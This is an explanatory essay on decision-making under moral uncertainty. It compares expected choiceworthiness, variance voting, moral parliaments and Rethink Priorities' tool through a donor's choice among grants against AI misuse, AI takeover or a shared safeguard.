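Greaves and Ord study the same effect in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist. They apply the averaging rule to someone who has credence in several views, including the total view, the average view, presentism (only past and present people count) and variable value views (extra people add less value as the population grows).

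In one of their cases, an action would make everyone alive slightly better off but raise the chance of extinction. On the total view, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of possible future people. The presentist gain stays the same, because it comes only from people alive now. On any other view that favors the action, its advantage stays below some limit. Once the future population is large enough, the total view determines the result for anyone with any credence in it, however small.

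Real populations may well be large enough for the total view to prevail even at low credence. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity has a million years left, with 7 billion people born in each century. Everyone now alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The sacrifice adds up to 7 million lifetimes, and the expected gain is 700 million. The total view therefore favors the sacrifice by 693 million lifetimes, 99 times as much as presentism opposes it. It prevails if a person's credence in it is more than about 1% of their credence in presentism. For a program to settle 100,000 other planets, Greaves and Ord's rough assumptions give a ratio of 100 million instead of 99.

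The three-grant example uses a larger future population than the 70 trillion people Greaves and Ord assume. With their figure, the takeover grant would still rank first at any credence in longtermism above about 1 in 2,800.

The argument holds only if the theories give scores as well as rankings, can compare any two options, and share a scale that stays the same as the population grows. If a person instead rescales the theories to give them equal influence, Greaves and Ord find that it is much harder for the total view to dominate the decision. The argument also requires that no rival theory has stakes that grow as fast in the opposite direction.

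Critical-level views can break this last condition. On these views, an extra life makes the world better only if its well-being is above a certain level, which most supporters set higher than zero. Someone who divides her credence among several such views should act as if she held a single view whose critical level is their average, weighted by credence. For example, 40% credence in the total view, which has a critical level of zero, and 10% in a view with a critical level of 10 are equivalent to 50% credence in a view with a critical level of 2. Greaves and Ord expect future lives to be better than this average level, so extinction would still be a huge loss. But if most future lives would be mediocre, a larger future would be worse, and the same arithmetic would count heavily against the takeover grant.

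### Swamping and fanaticism

Swamping happens when a moral theory held with low credence determines the result because the stakes are much larger under it. A donor who funds work on AI takeover instead of misuse gives up 16,000 lives on the present-generation view and gains about 9.8 billion on the longtermist view. The gain is more than 600,000 times the loss, so it makes little difference that she thinks the present-generation view is four times as likely.

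High stakes do not always have this effect. MacAskill and colleagues discuss Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the global poor. They guess that keeping the money if Singer is right is 10 to 100 times as bad as giving it away if he is wrong. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness then favors giving only if a person's credence in Singer's conclusion is above a threshold between 1% and 10%, and reasonable people could be on either side of it. With longtermism, nearly everyone who takes the view at all seriously is above the threshold.

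Fanaticism means letting a tiny probability of an enormous value decide a choice. In Bostrom's Pascal's Mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a woman for her wallet and promises in return any finite reward she names, which he says he can deliver by secret powers. If she gives his story any credence at all, some reward is large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, yet most people think she should keep it.

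A credence of 20% is far higher than anyone would have in the mugger's story, so the donor's choice at 20% is not fanatical in this sense. But under the same formula, she would also give everything to work on AI takeover at a credence of 3 in a million. If she accepts the result at 20%, she has to accept it at 3 in a million too, or explain why the two cases differ.

### Repairs from decision theory

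MacAskill and colleagues point out that people who are unsure about the facts also face the fanaticism problem. They think the best solution in that case will probably be the best one for moral uncertainty too. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers the main proposed solutions and concludes that none can easily solve the problem for maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC).

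One proposed solution to fanaticism is to limit how much value any outcome can have. Someone who accepts such a limit can ignore Pascal's mugger, because no reward he promises could be valuable enough to make up for how unlikely he is to deliver it. But in MEC the scores come from moral theories, and some theories have no limit. On the total view, each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before. Someone could invent a version of the total view with a limit, but that would be a different theory, and she would probably still have some credence in the original.

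She could instead accept the theories' scores but be cautious about how she pursues them. Baker models this by putting each score through a curve that flattens as it approaches a ceiling, then averaging the results. This stops fanaticism, but it can hide real differences in what is at stake. Suppose the donor in the three-grant example uses a curve with a ceiling of 100,000 lives. The scores on the present-generation view hardly change, but on the longtermist view all three grants reach the ceiling, since even the misuse grant saves 200 million future lives. Takeover therefore loses its 50-to-1 advantage, and misuse wins. The choice of ceiling matters far more than her credences do, since misuse would win even if she had 99% credence in longtermism, but takeover would win again with a ceiling of a trillion lives.

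Baker also thinks that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should be unsure whether this much caution is right. That person would then have some credence in both plain MEC and the cautious version, and would need a way to choose between them. The stakes look far higher under plain MEC, so it could dominate this choice even at low credence, and the fanaticism problem would return.

Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows a cautious person to give less weight to the probability of a good outcome, for example by squaring it. Squaring the donor's 20% credence in longtermism reduces it to 4%, but work on takeover still ranks far above work on misuse, and it would rank higher at any credence above about 0.16%. As long as small probabilities keep some weight, large enough stakes can make up for the reduction. Rounding small probabilities down to zero would prevent this, but a person who did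 so might accept a tiny chance of doom in exchange for a near-certain penny, because she would treat the gamble as a free penny.

Another approach is to ignore whatever one knows to be false. Most people would say they know the mugger is lying. But Baker argues that nobody knows that longtermism is false, or that all theories with absolute prohibitions are false. Amplified theories are also hard to rule out. They rank options exactly as a familiar theory does but make everything matter far more, so the usual tests of a moral theory, such as whether it gives plausible verdicts, do not distinguish them from the original.

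Amplified theories could even outweigh longtermism. Suppose the donor moves one percentage point of her credence to a version of the present-generation view on which each present life counts 100 million times as much. All the money would then go to preventing misuse. If she moved another point to an equally amplified longtermist view, it would all go back to preventing takeover. MacAskill and colleagues say that people should have much less credence in extreme versions of a theory than in moderate ones. That is reasonable, but it solves the problem only if credence falls faster than the stakes rise, and it is not clear why it should.

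### Silence or fanaticism

The fanaticism problem is worse when the stakes are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten people by telling a slightly harmful lie. He is 99% sure that he should lie, and gives the remaining 1% to an absolutist view that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If lying has a score of minus infinity on that view, no number of lives saved can make up for it, so under MEC Doug should let the ten people die.

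But Doug presumably also has some credence in a view on which it is infinitely wrong not to save them. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong. Infinity minus infinity has no defined value, so the formula cannot rank the options. MacAskill and colleagues admit that this "simply breaks MEC."

One way to repair the formula is to add a rule that selects the option with the highest chance of infinite good minus its chance of infinite bad. Baker objects that theories with infinite stakes would then determine every decision. A person would have to turn down a guaranteed, astronomically large finite good for a gamble that almost certainly causes enormous suffering, as long as the gamble had a slightly better chance of infinite good than of infinite bad. Another repair is to use number systems in which infinite quantities can be added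 and subtracted sensibly. The formula could then rank the options again, but any real chance of an infinite good would still outweigh every finite good.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) either gives no answer or gives a fanatical one. A fanatical answer might not support AI safety at all, since even 10¹⁶ lives are negligible compared with infinite stakes. Baker thinks a person who accepted this would have to look for the most plausible theories with infinite stakes, and would end up studying comparative religion and mysticism.

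MacAskill and colleagues offer two partial answers. They suggest that an absolutist theory might only rank options, and so have no infinite score to put into the formula. Or the theories might agree on how bad it is to lie rather than on how good it is to save a life. Saving a life would then have only infinitesimal value on the absolutist view, and Doug could tell the lie. If he were unsure which comparison was right, even a little credence in this one would be enough for him to do so. These answers may deal with absolutism, but they don't help with longtermism, because its stakes are finite and measured in the same unit as those of the present-generation view.

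### The costs of avoiding fanaticism

Some philosophers think fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives. Suppose a donor can save 1,000 people for certain, or take a 99.9% chance of saving a million. The gamble seems clearly better. She can then make another trade, which multiplies her chance of success by 0.999 and the number of people she would save by 1,000. Each trade looks as good as the last. After 20,000 of them, her chance of saving anyone is about 2 in a billion.

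In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2023), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a sequence of this kind to argue that every theory of how to choose under risk leads to one of three results. Taking every trade means giving up a sure thing for almost no chance of success. Stopping at some point means turning down a vastly larger benefit to avoid a very slight increase in risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

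Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on distant events they cannot affect. For example, if total value has an upper limit, then the more good lives the world has already had, the closer it is to that limit and the less good it does to save people now. A donor might therefore need to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before choosing between two grants.

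These arguments make fanaticism easier to accept, but they do not show that MEC is right. Baker points out that other methods, such as following one's favorite theory or setting up a moral parliament, do not average scores across theories and so avoid this form of fanaticism. This advantage is limited, because the delegates in a moral parliament would still need a view about grants that have only a tiny chance of preventing a disaster.

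### Why 20% may be enough

A defender of MEC can also argue that the donor's case is not fanatical. Greaves and Ord compare choices about extinction to home insurance, which people sensibly buy even though their chance of ever claiming on it is well under 1%. Given the state of the debate, they think an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the total view or something close to it. The total view also recommends nothing abhorrent here, since most people already think extinction would be very bad. If it is acceptable for the total view to swamp other views at 1% credence, it should also be acceptable at 20%.

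This answers the worry about tiny credences, but the takeover grant also has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a takeover. Some people might call it fanatical to spend $100 million on those odds, even if they were certain of longtermism. Yet drivers wear seat belts on trips so short that the chance of a fatal crash is even lower. The objection would also count against the misuse grant, which has only a 1-in-50,000 chance of preventing the pandemic it targets.

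A second, hypothetical donor is certain that future people count but unsure whether there will be any. She thinks there is an 80% chance that humanity will die out soon for reasons nobody can affect, and a 20% chance that 10¹⁶ people will live if no pandemic or takeover prevents it. Her expected figures are the same as the first donor's. Few people who accept her assumptions would object if she gave everything to preventing takeover. Anyone who thinks the first donor should do something else has to explain why moral doubt should be treated differently from doubt about the facts, and MacAskill and Ord deny that it should be.

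The explanation may be that the second donor is making a bet by her own standards, while the first thinks those standards are probably wrong and that the money will probably do only a fifth as much good as it could. Many people feel that a view she finds four times as likely as the other should have some influence on the budget. Greaves and Ord suggest that the strangest results of MEC call for only a small change to the rule, aimed at extremely low probabilities and extremely high stakes. That change would not help the first donor, because her 20% credence in the other view is not extremely low. To give the present-generation view any real influence, she would have to reject MEC for ordinary cases too. Greaves and Ord do not recommend this, but they concede that it would not be unreasonable.

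## Giving each moral theory an equal scale: variance voting

A donor who thinks that a view with 80% credence should affect her choice can still average across theories after rescaling each one's scores so that all theories have the same spread. This rescaling is called normalization.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) compares several ways to give moral theories an equal scale. It tentatively favors giving every theory the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. MacAskill and colleagues defend the same method in their book and call it variance voting.

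### The calculation

The donor lists her options and each theory's score for every option. For each theory, she subtracts the mean score from every score and divides the result by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. She then weights the new scores by her credence in each theory and adds them up as before.

In the three-grant example, the present-generation scores are 20,000, 14,000 and 4,000. Their mean is about 12,667 and their standard deviation about 6,600, so the misuse grant's new score is (20,000 − 12,667)/6,600, or 1.11. The longtermist scores have a mean of 5.4 × 10⁹ and a standard deviation of about 4.02 × 10⁹.

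| Grant | Present-generation view | Longtermist view | Total at 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1.11 | −1.29 | **0.63** |
| Shared safeguard | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Takeover | −1.31 | 1.14 | −0.82 |

The whole budget now goes to misuse. On either view, the best and worst grants are about 2.4 standard deviations apart, so the much larger longtermist stakes no longer matter. Misuse gets the budget if the donor's credence in longtermism is below about 39%, the shared safeguard gets it between 39% and 60%, and takeover gets it above 60%. A donor who is roughly torn between the two views therefore funds the safeguard, whereas maximizing expected choiceworthiness favored it only at credences between one and 2.5 in a million.

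The method is much cruder with only two options, because each theory's better option always scores 1 and its worse option −1, however far apart they were originally. If the donor could choose only between misuse and takeover, the totals would be 0.6 and −0.6. She would follow whichever view she found more likely, even if her credence in it were only 51%.

### Theories without a common unit

MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting for moral theories whose units of value can't be converted into each other. Even similar theories can have this problem, such as utilitarianism, which counts all gains in well-being equally, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. Both theories imply that saving the two is twice as good as saving one, so it seems natural to treat saving one as equally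 valuable on each theory.

But suppose the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. If Annie has lived 16 years, saving her adds 9 utilitarian units and 1 prioritarian unit. If she has lived 64 years, saving her still adds 9 utilitarian units but only about 0.54 prioritarian units. One prioritarian unit is therefore worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and almost 17 in the second, and neither rate seems more correct.

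When theories do share a unit, MacAskill and colleagues keep them on their common scale. If a third theory does not fit on that scale, they rescale the comparable theories together as one block. So a donor who thinks a present life has the same value on both of her views should not use variance voting, and under MacAskill and colleagues' rules she still gives everything to preventing takeover. Variance voting suits someone who believes in special duties to the present generation and cannot say how the weight of those duties compares with the value of future lives.

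### Why variance

The philosopher Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed equalizing the range, so that the best option's score is the same on every theory, and the worst option's score is too. In the three-grant example, this gives almost the same result as equalizing the variance, and the winner again changes at about 39% and 60%.

The two methods can differ greatly when a theory sorts most acts into two groups. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong and 99% in a form of utilitarianism with limits, on which nothing can be worse than forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. If the two theories have the same range over all possible acts, a lie is as bad on the first as the agony of 10 billion people is on the second. Sophie therefore may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism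 is only one in 100 million. Equalizing the variance reduces the problem. The absolutist theory puts nearly every act at one end of its scale or the other, so its variance is large for its range, and rescaling brings the two ends closer together.

The aim is "equal say," meaning that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. MacAskill and colleagues measure influence in two ways. The first is how far a theory's scores are from being uniform, since a theory that gives every option the same score has no influence. If the scores are coordinates in a space with one dimension for each option, this distance depends only on their standard deviation. The second measure, borrowed from the study of elections, is how much the final choice improves, by a theory's own standards, when a person's credence in that theory rises slightly, averaged over all the ways she might have divided her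 credence. Only scaling theories to equal variance makes this gain the same for every theory.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord show that slightly different assumptions in these proofs would support equalizing the range, or the average gap between two options, instead of the variance. They prefer variance because it is the only method that both approaches can support, and because it follows from the assumptions they consider most natural.

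### Which options are on the list

Suppose the donor considers a fourth grant, for a campaign to delay advanced AI. It would save 6 billion future lives, the same as the safeguard, but it would hold back new medicines and cause a net loss of 30,000 present lives. Nobody would choose it over the safeguard, but with it on the list, the totals at 80/20 are 0.44 for misuse, 0.52 for the safeguard, 0.34 for takeover and −1.30 for the campaign, so the money goes to the safeguard instead of the misuse grant. If the campaign caused a net loss of 70,000 present lives, the money would go to the takeover grant.

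This happens because the campaign's very low score raises the standard deviation on the present-generation view from 6,600 to about 19,300. Dividing by the larger number reduces the misuse grant's advantage over the safeguard on that view from 0.91 to 0.31. On the longtermist view, the gaps between the original three grants grow slightly. A campaign that is worse for people alive today therefore gives their interests less weight in the choice among those three grants.

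Removing an option can also change the result. A donor with 45% credence in longtermism would choose the safeguard from the original three grants. If the takeover grant became unavailable, leaving only two options, she would switch to misuse because she finds the present-generation view more likely.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that their method can behave in this way. Such behavior encourages tactical voting in elections, but they point out that moral theories cannot misreport their rankings, and that a person who misstates them deceives only herself. This is less reassuring for a foundation, where the staff who draw up the shortlist could change where the money goes without changing any estimates. Other forms of rescaling would not remove the problem. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked on the question with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord,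 any method that is independent of irrelevant options either lets one theory decide everything or sometimes picks an option that every theory ranks below another available option.

Even listing the same work twice changes the result. If the donor split the takeover grant into two equally good grants to different laboratories, the safeguard would overtake misuse at a credence of 37.8% instead of 38.7%. To prevent this, MacAskill and colleagues give each option a size, and when an option is split in two, the new options share its size. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) objects that this does not help when someone adds a real duplicate instead of splitting an option, and that nothing justifies one choice of sizes over another.

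The two works that defend variance voting disagree about which options to measure the variance over. In their book, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively include only the options available in the decision at hand, partly because nobody could list every possible option. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to average the variance over all the decisions a person might face. They show that using only the available options can lead to choices that go in a circle. Suppose a donor is divided equally among three views. The first ranks misuse above the safeguard and the safeguard above takeover, the second ranks the safeguard above takeover and takeover above misuse, and the third ranks takeover above misuse and misuse above the safeguard. If she compares two grants at a time, two of the three views always agree, so she prefers misuse to the safeguard, the safeguard to takeover, and takeover to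 misuse.

The length of the list can matter more than any of the donor's credences. Suppose the three-grant decision is one of ten she might equally well face, and the other nine have similar stakes for present people but no effect on the far future. The average longtermist variance is then a tenth as large, so its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of about 3.2, and the longtermist gaps between the grants count about 3.2 times as much. At 20% credence, she would choose the safeguard. If the decision were one of a hundred, she would choose takeover. This is somewhat reasonable, because longtermism would have most of its influence on the few decisions that affect the long term. But to use the longer list, a donor has to guess how rare such decisions are.

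### The price of ignoring stakes

Rescaling stops fanaticism. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a million also multiplies their standard deviation by a million, so the rescaled scores stay the same. An amplified version of longtermism therefore has no more influence than the ordinary one. Baker thinks preventing fanaticism this way isn't worth it, because rescaling also removes differences in stakes that should count.

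He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of what people owe the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that teaches people to take it easy. If both theories have equal say, the case for bowling counts as much as the case for saving lives, yet it seems obvious that this person should put much more time and money into helping others than into bowling.

The three-grant example has the same problem. If the grants saved only 20, 14 and 4 present lives instead of thousands, the rescaled scores would be unchanged, and misuse would still get the whole budget. To save 16 more people now, the donor would give up about 9.8 billion expected future lives, which count on a view she thinks has a one-in-five chance of being right.

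MacAskill and colleagues reply that if there is no fact about how the stakes on one theory compare with those on another, the method leaves nothing out. This answers Baker only where people have no firm sense of the relative stakes, and the people in his example do have one. A donor who counts a life the same on both of her views cannot use this reply, and swamping is most severe for her.

### A plan that every theory rates as worse

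Gustafsson has an objection that does not depend on comparing stakes between theories. Suppose a donor has 50% credence in a present-generation view and 50% in a longtermist view. She knows that a new philosophy paper will soon raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but not which one. If her credence in the present-generation view rises, she will choose between a specialized grant, which scores 5 on that view and 1 on the longtermist view, and a compromise that scores 4 on both. If her credence in the longtermist view rises, she will have the same choice with the specialized grant's scores reversed.

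Since she will have only two options, variance voting tells her to follow the more likely view and pick the specialized grant in either case. By her own credences, if the present-generation view is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will favor it. Her plan's expected score on that view is therefore 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the compromise would score 4. The figures are the same for the longtermist view. So she knows before the paper appears that her plan has a lower expected score than the compromise on both views. This holds for any change in her credence of less than 25 percentage points.

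Gustafsson also gives a longer version in which chance alone determines which choice the donor faces, since it may seem artificial for the grants on offer to depend on what the paper argues. The result is similar. The donor could avoid the problem by deciding now to choose the compromise and sticking to it. Gustafsson replies that she would then be ignoring new moral evidence, and that nothing is special enough about the time when she made the plan for it to bind her later.

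Gustafsson's argument also applies to equalizing the range and to following one's favorite theory. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as the person keeps the same exchange rate between theories, even an arbitrary one. Gustafsson suspects that no rate is better supported than any other, but concludes that this method might still be the best. A donor who makes grants every year and expects to keep changing her mind therefore has a good reason to choose an exchange rate and keep to it.

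### Asking what the donor would want

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes taking the scores from the person instead of the theories. For each theory, she imagines that it is true and asks how much she would want each option, all things considered. She then weights the answers by her credences and adds them up:

ED(A) = P(T₁) × d(A|T₁) + … + P(Tₙ) × d(A|Tₙ)

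Here P(T₁) is her credence in T₁, and d(A|T₁) is how strongly she would desire option A if T₁ were true. All the scores measure the strength of one person's desires, so she doesn't need to convert units of moral value. The method also works for a theory that supplies no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, because she can still ask how much she would want to avoid lying if that theory were true.

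This can also prevent swamping. A donor might believe that 10 billion expected future lives would matter enormously if longtermism were true, without expecting to want them half a million times as much as 20,000 present lives. Suppose that within each view, her desires are proportional to the lives each grant saves. Her choice then depends on the ratio of how strongly she would want the takeover grant if longtermism were true to how strongly she would want the misuse grant if the present-generation view were true. With 20% credence in longtermism, she would choose misuse if the ratio were below about 2, the safeguard if it were between 2 and 5, and takeover if it were higher. Unlike variance voting, this method ranks the three grants the same way whatever else is on the list, and it still lets higher stakes count for more if she cares about them.

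One objection is that moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, so someone who believed longtermism would have to want what it recommends. Makins replies that a belief can motivate someone less strongly than the theory's stakes would call for. If motivation had to match the stakes, longtermism would again swamp the other theories.

Makins offers the method as an account of instrumental rationality, which is about how well people's choices serve their ends. By this standard, a donor who would hardly care about future generations even if she were sure they counted equally is not irrational, though she may deserve moral criticism. The method therefore cannot help someone who is unsure how much she ought to care. If she is fully committed to doing what morality requires, her desires will match each theory's own scores, and with 20% credence in longtermism she will again give the whole $100 million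 to work on AI takeover.

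## The moral parliament: from Bostrom's proposal to Rethink Priorities' tool

Variance voting gives moral theories equal influence by rescaling their scores, but it still adds the scores up. In a blog post from January 2009, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom suggested that a person instead imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and she acts on the result. For the donor in the three-grant example, a parliament of 100 would have 80 delegates for the present-generation view and 20 for the longtermist view.

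Bostrom gave the example of a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly choose whatever was best for her. But the utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues in return for support on the few they cared about most, so she might donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. Bostrom, who was working on the problem with the philosopher Toby Ord, presented the model as a metaphor that left much unspecified. Newberry and Ord later developed it in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021).

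### Votes worth trading

Under majority voting, the 80 present-generation delegates could win every vote. The 20 longtermist delegates would have nothing to offer them, because switching 20 votes from one grant to another could not change the result. Newberry and Ord therefore prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In a parliament of 100, each vote then adds one percentage point to an option's chance of winning, so even a large majority has reason to care how the minority votes.

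A real lottery would sometimes commit a person to an option that hardly any delegate supports. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord keep a trick from Bostrom's post. The delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will follow, but the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice, but these delegates are imaginary and know only what the person imagining them stipulates.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She would enjoy a pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare counts, 30% in one that adds vertebrates such as pigs, 10% in one that adds all animals, including clams, and 20% in an absolute ban on eating pork. Under her favorite theory, she should choose the pie. The clams are the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But 60 of her 100 delegates strongly oppose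 the pie and 10 strongly oppose the clams, while none strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would probably settle on the curry but admit that the example lacks the detail to prove it.

### The three grants in parliament

Suppose the donor must give all $100 million to one grant. At first, the present-generation delegates all plan to vote for the misuse grant, and the longtermist delegates all plan to vote for the takeover grant.

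With 50 delegates on each side, the lottery saves the same expected number of lives as splitting the money evenly, 12,000 present and 5.1 × 10⁹ future. The shared safeguard would save more of both, so all 100 delegates vote for it.

At 80/20, the present-generation delegates refuse this deal because the lottery already gives them 0.8 × 20,000 + 0.2 × 4,000 = 16,800 expected present lives, more than the safeguard's 14,000. The longtermist delegates would accept it, since the lottery gives them only 2.16 × 10⁹ future lives. Both groups prefer the safeguard to the lottery only if the donor's credence in longtermism is between 37.5% and about 59%, almost the same range in which variance voting selects the safeguard.

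The delegates at 80/20 can still make a smaller deal, in which one delegate from each side switches to the safeguard. The present-generation side gains 100 expected lives from the longtermist's switch and loses 60 from its own delegate's switch. The longtermist side gains 58 million future lives and gives up 40 million. After 20 such swaps, the longtermists have no more votes to trade, and the count is 60 for the misuse grant and 40 for the safeguard. If the lottery were real, both sides would be better off than before.

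But the lottery is not real, so the misuse grant wins by 60 votes to 40, as it would have under majority voting. To change this, the longtermist delegates would have to bargain harder. Their 20 votes are worth 2,000 lives to the other side, which would trade up to 33 votes for them. If the longtermists got at least 31, the safeguard would win. Where the whole $100 million goes therefore depends on how the two sides divide the gains from trade, and Newberry and Ord give no rule for that.

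The parliament prevents swamping. A theory's power comes from its number of delegates, so multiplying the size of the future by a million would leave every bargain above unchanged. Someone with 1% credence in longtermism would have one longtermist delegate, who could win at most a few votes for the safeguard. Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), that person would spend the whole budget on preventing takeover.

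Voting on several decisions together lets a minority propose more compromises. If the donor made a grant of this kind every year for ten years, the delegates could vote on plans for the whole decade. A plan with six years of misuse work and four years of the safeguard would save 176,000 present lives and 2.52 × 10¹⁰ future ones. Both sides prefer that plan to an 80/20 lottery between ten years of misuse work and ten years of takeover work, so all 100 delegates could vote for it, and the trick would no longer hurt the minority.

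Newberry and Ord argue that if a person convenes her parliament separately for each choice, she may make a series of decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than another series she could have made. A single vote on everything she will ever do would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. They recommend using common sense to choose which decisions to bring to parliament. They also concede that a parliament may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, as can happen under variance voting.

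### Options that only a parliament could choose

Newberry and Ord also argue that MEC is bad at finding compromises. They imagine two options, each excellent on one theory and barely tolerable on the other. Many people would find neither acceptable and would prefer something fairly good on both. On a graph with one theory's scores on each axis, MEC can never select a compromise that lies below the straight line between the two options, whatever the person's credences and however she compares the theories.

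Some parliaments could select such a compromise, but the recommended one might not. Suppose the safeguard saved only 11,000 present lives and 5 × 10⁹ future ones, putting it below the line between the other two grants. Delegates who care only about expected lives would reject it, because the 50/50 lottery saves more present and future lives in expectation. They would choose the safeguard only if they disliked gambling or followed a different voting rule. The objection to MEC may therefore be a case for caution about risk, which a person could adopt without imagining any delegates.

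### How Rethink Priorities' tool scores a project

A parliament of two views and three grants can be worked out by hand, but most donors consider more of both. *Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, July 2024) introduced a website that does the calculations. Rethink Priorities is a research organization that studies how to do good on a large scale, and its 2026 Cross-Cause Fund draws on the tool.

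The delegates in the tool represent worldviews, which are sets of moral and factual assumptions used to judge where money does the most good, though Rethink Priorities puts most of the factual assumptions into its descriptions of the projects. Each worldview has an attitude to risk, as well as weights, usually from 0 to 1, for how much it values different beneficiaries (humans, birds and mammals, fish, invertebrates), people alive now or later, creating good or preventing harm, and goods such as pleasure or justice.

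The tool comes with 19 hypothetical projects. Each has a scale, the value it would create if it succeeded and everything it did counted fully. The user also enters what share of the benefits goes to each kind of beneficiary, and the chances that the project does nothing, backfires or succeeds far beyond expectations.

For example, suppose a project has a scale of 1,000, with 90% of its benefits going to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. Under a worldview that gives animals half weight, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of the benefits count. If only 20% go to people alive now and everyone else gets zero weight, the score falls to 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 190, before any adjustment for risk or for the kind of good involved. With the same weight for animals but equal weight for future people, the project would score 950.

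Someone using this formula to test a larger future has to change two numbers. Raising only the scale of a project to prevent extinction also raises its benefits to present people, so the project looks better even on a worldview that ignores the future.

On the tool's page, Rethink Priorities lists scores from a worldview that counts the welfare of all individuals, present or future, human or not. A project called Lawyers for Chickens gets 137, Pandemics No More 113, a tuberculosis project 54 and cash transfers 14. These scores are weak evidence about real charities, because the projects are invented and Rethink Priorities chose the default scales partly to make each worldview's rankings look intuitive. Its researchers spent many hours on the settings and found it hard to agree.

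The results depend heavily on each project's scale. The Cassandra Fund, for example, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. With its default scale, more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project, it did poorly under MEC, bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities made the scale ten times larger, MEC and bargaining favored the project, but approval voting still did not.

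### Several ways to count the same delegates

Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains the procedures a user can choose from. They include MEC and following one's favorite theory, neither of which involves voting. Under approval voting, delegates approve every allocation that gives them at least 80% of the value of their ideal one, and the allocation with the most approvals wins. Ranked choice voting repeatedly eliminates the project with the fewest first-place votes. The Borda method gives a project a point for each rival ranked below it and subtracts one for each ranked above it. In the Moral Marketplace, each worldview's delegates spend their own share of the budget. In Nash bargaining, delegates look for a deal that is better for all of them than spending those shares separately.

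At 80/20, with constant returns and a budget the donor can divide, these procedures would give the following results for the three grants.

| Procedure | Use of the $100 million |
|---|---|
| Favorite theory | All to misuse |
| Ranked choice or Borda | All to misuse |
| Approval voting (80% bar) | Any allocation that saves at least 16,000 present lives |
| MEC | All to takeover |
| Moral Marketplace | $80 million to misuse, $20 million to takeover |
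| Nash bargaining | A mix of misuse work and the safeguard |

The result of approval voting depends on how much of their view's best result delegates require before they approve an allocation. If they require 80%, no allocation satisfies both views, so the larger group prevails. If they require 55%, all 100 delegates would approve of giving everything to the safeguard, which achieves 70% of the best result on one view and 60% on the other. Ranked choice voting would eliminate the safeguard in the first round, however credence is divided between the views, because neither view ranks it first.

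### The same beliefs, different budgets

Rethink Priorities ran several procedures on a parliament meant to resemble the effective altruism movement, based on a 2019 survey in which about 67% of respondents identified with utilitarianism. The delegates considered three projects each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Following the favorite theory directed the money to catastrophic risk. MEC funded shrimp welfare and AI, and ranked choice voting gave everything to shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread the money across causes, with surprisingly little for standard global health projects, and the Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining spread it most widely. The tool assumes diminishing returns by default, which encourages spreading, but the same general pattern appeared without that assumption.

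Davis (2025), the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, later used the tool to argue against confidence in any one cause, in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*. He gave equal credence to every theory in the tool, then to all of them except Nietzscheanism, then only to the consequentialist ones. He also tried an uneven distribution that favored popular theories. He found that, depending on the procedure, the same moral and factual beliefs could lead to global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risk receiving at least 75% of the money, and in some cases close to 100%.

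Davis then added a tenth project, on reducing the worst pest management practices. In the consequentialist parliament, this changed the Borda result substantially and the other results slightly. The three-grant example shows how adding an option can change the Borda result. At 55% credence in longtermism, the Borda method selects the takeover grant. Suppose the donor adds a second misuse grant that saves 19,000 present lives and 190 million future ones, slightly fewer of each than the original. Every delegate ranks it below the original misuse grant, so the original gains a point from each of them. The original misuse grant now wins, even though the donor has learned nothing new about misuse or takeover.

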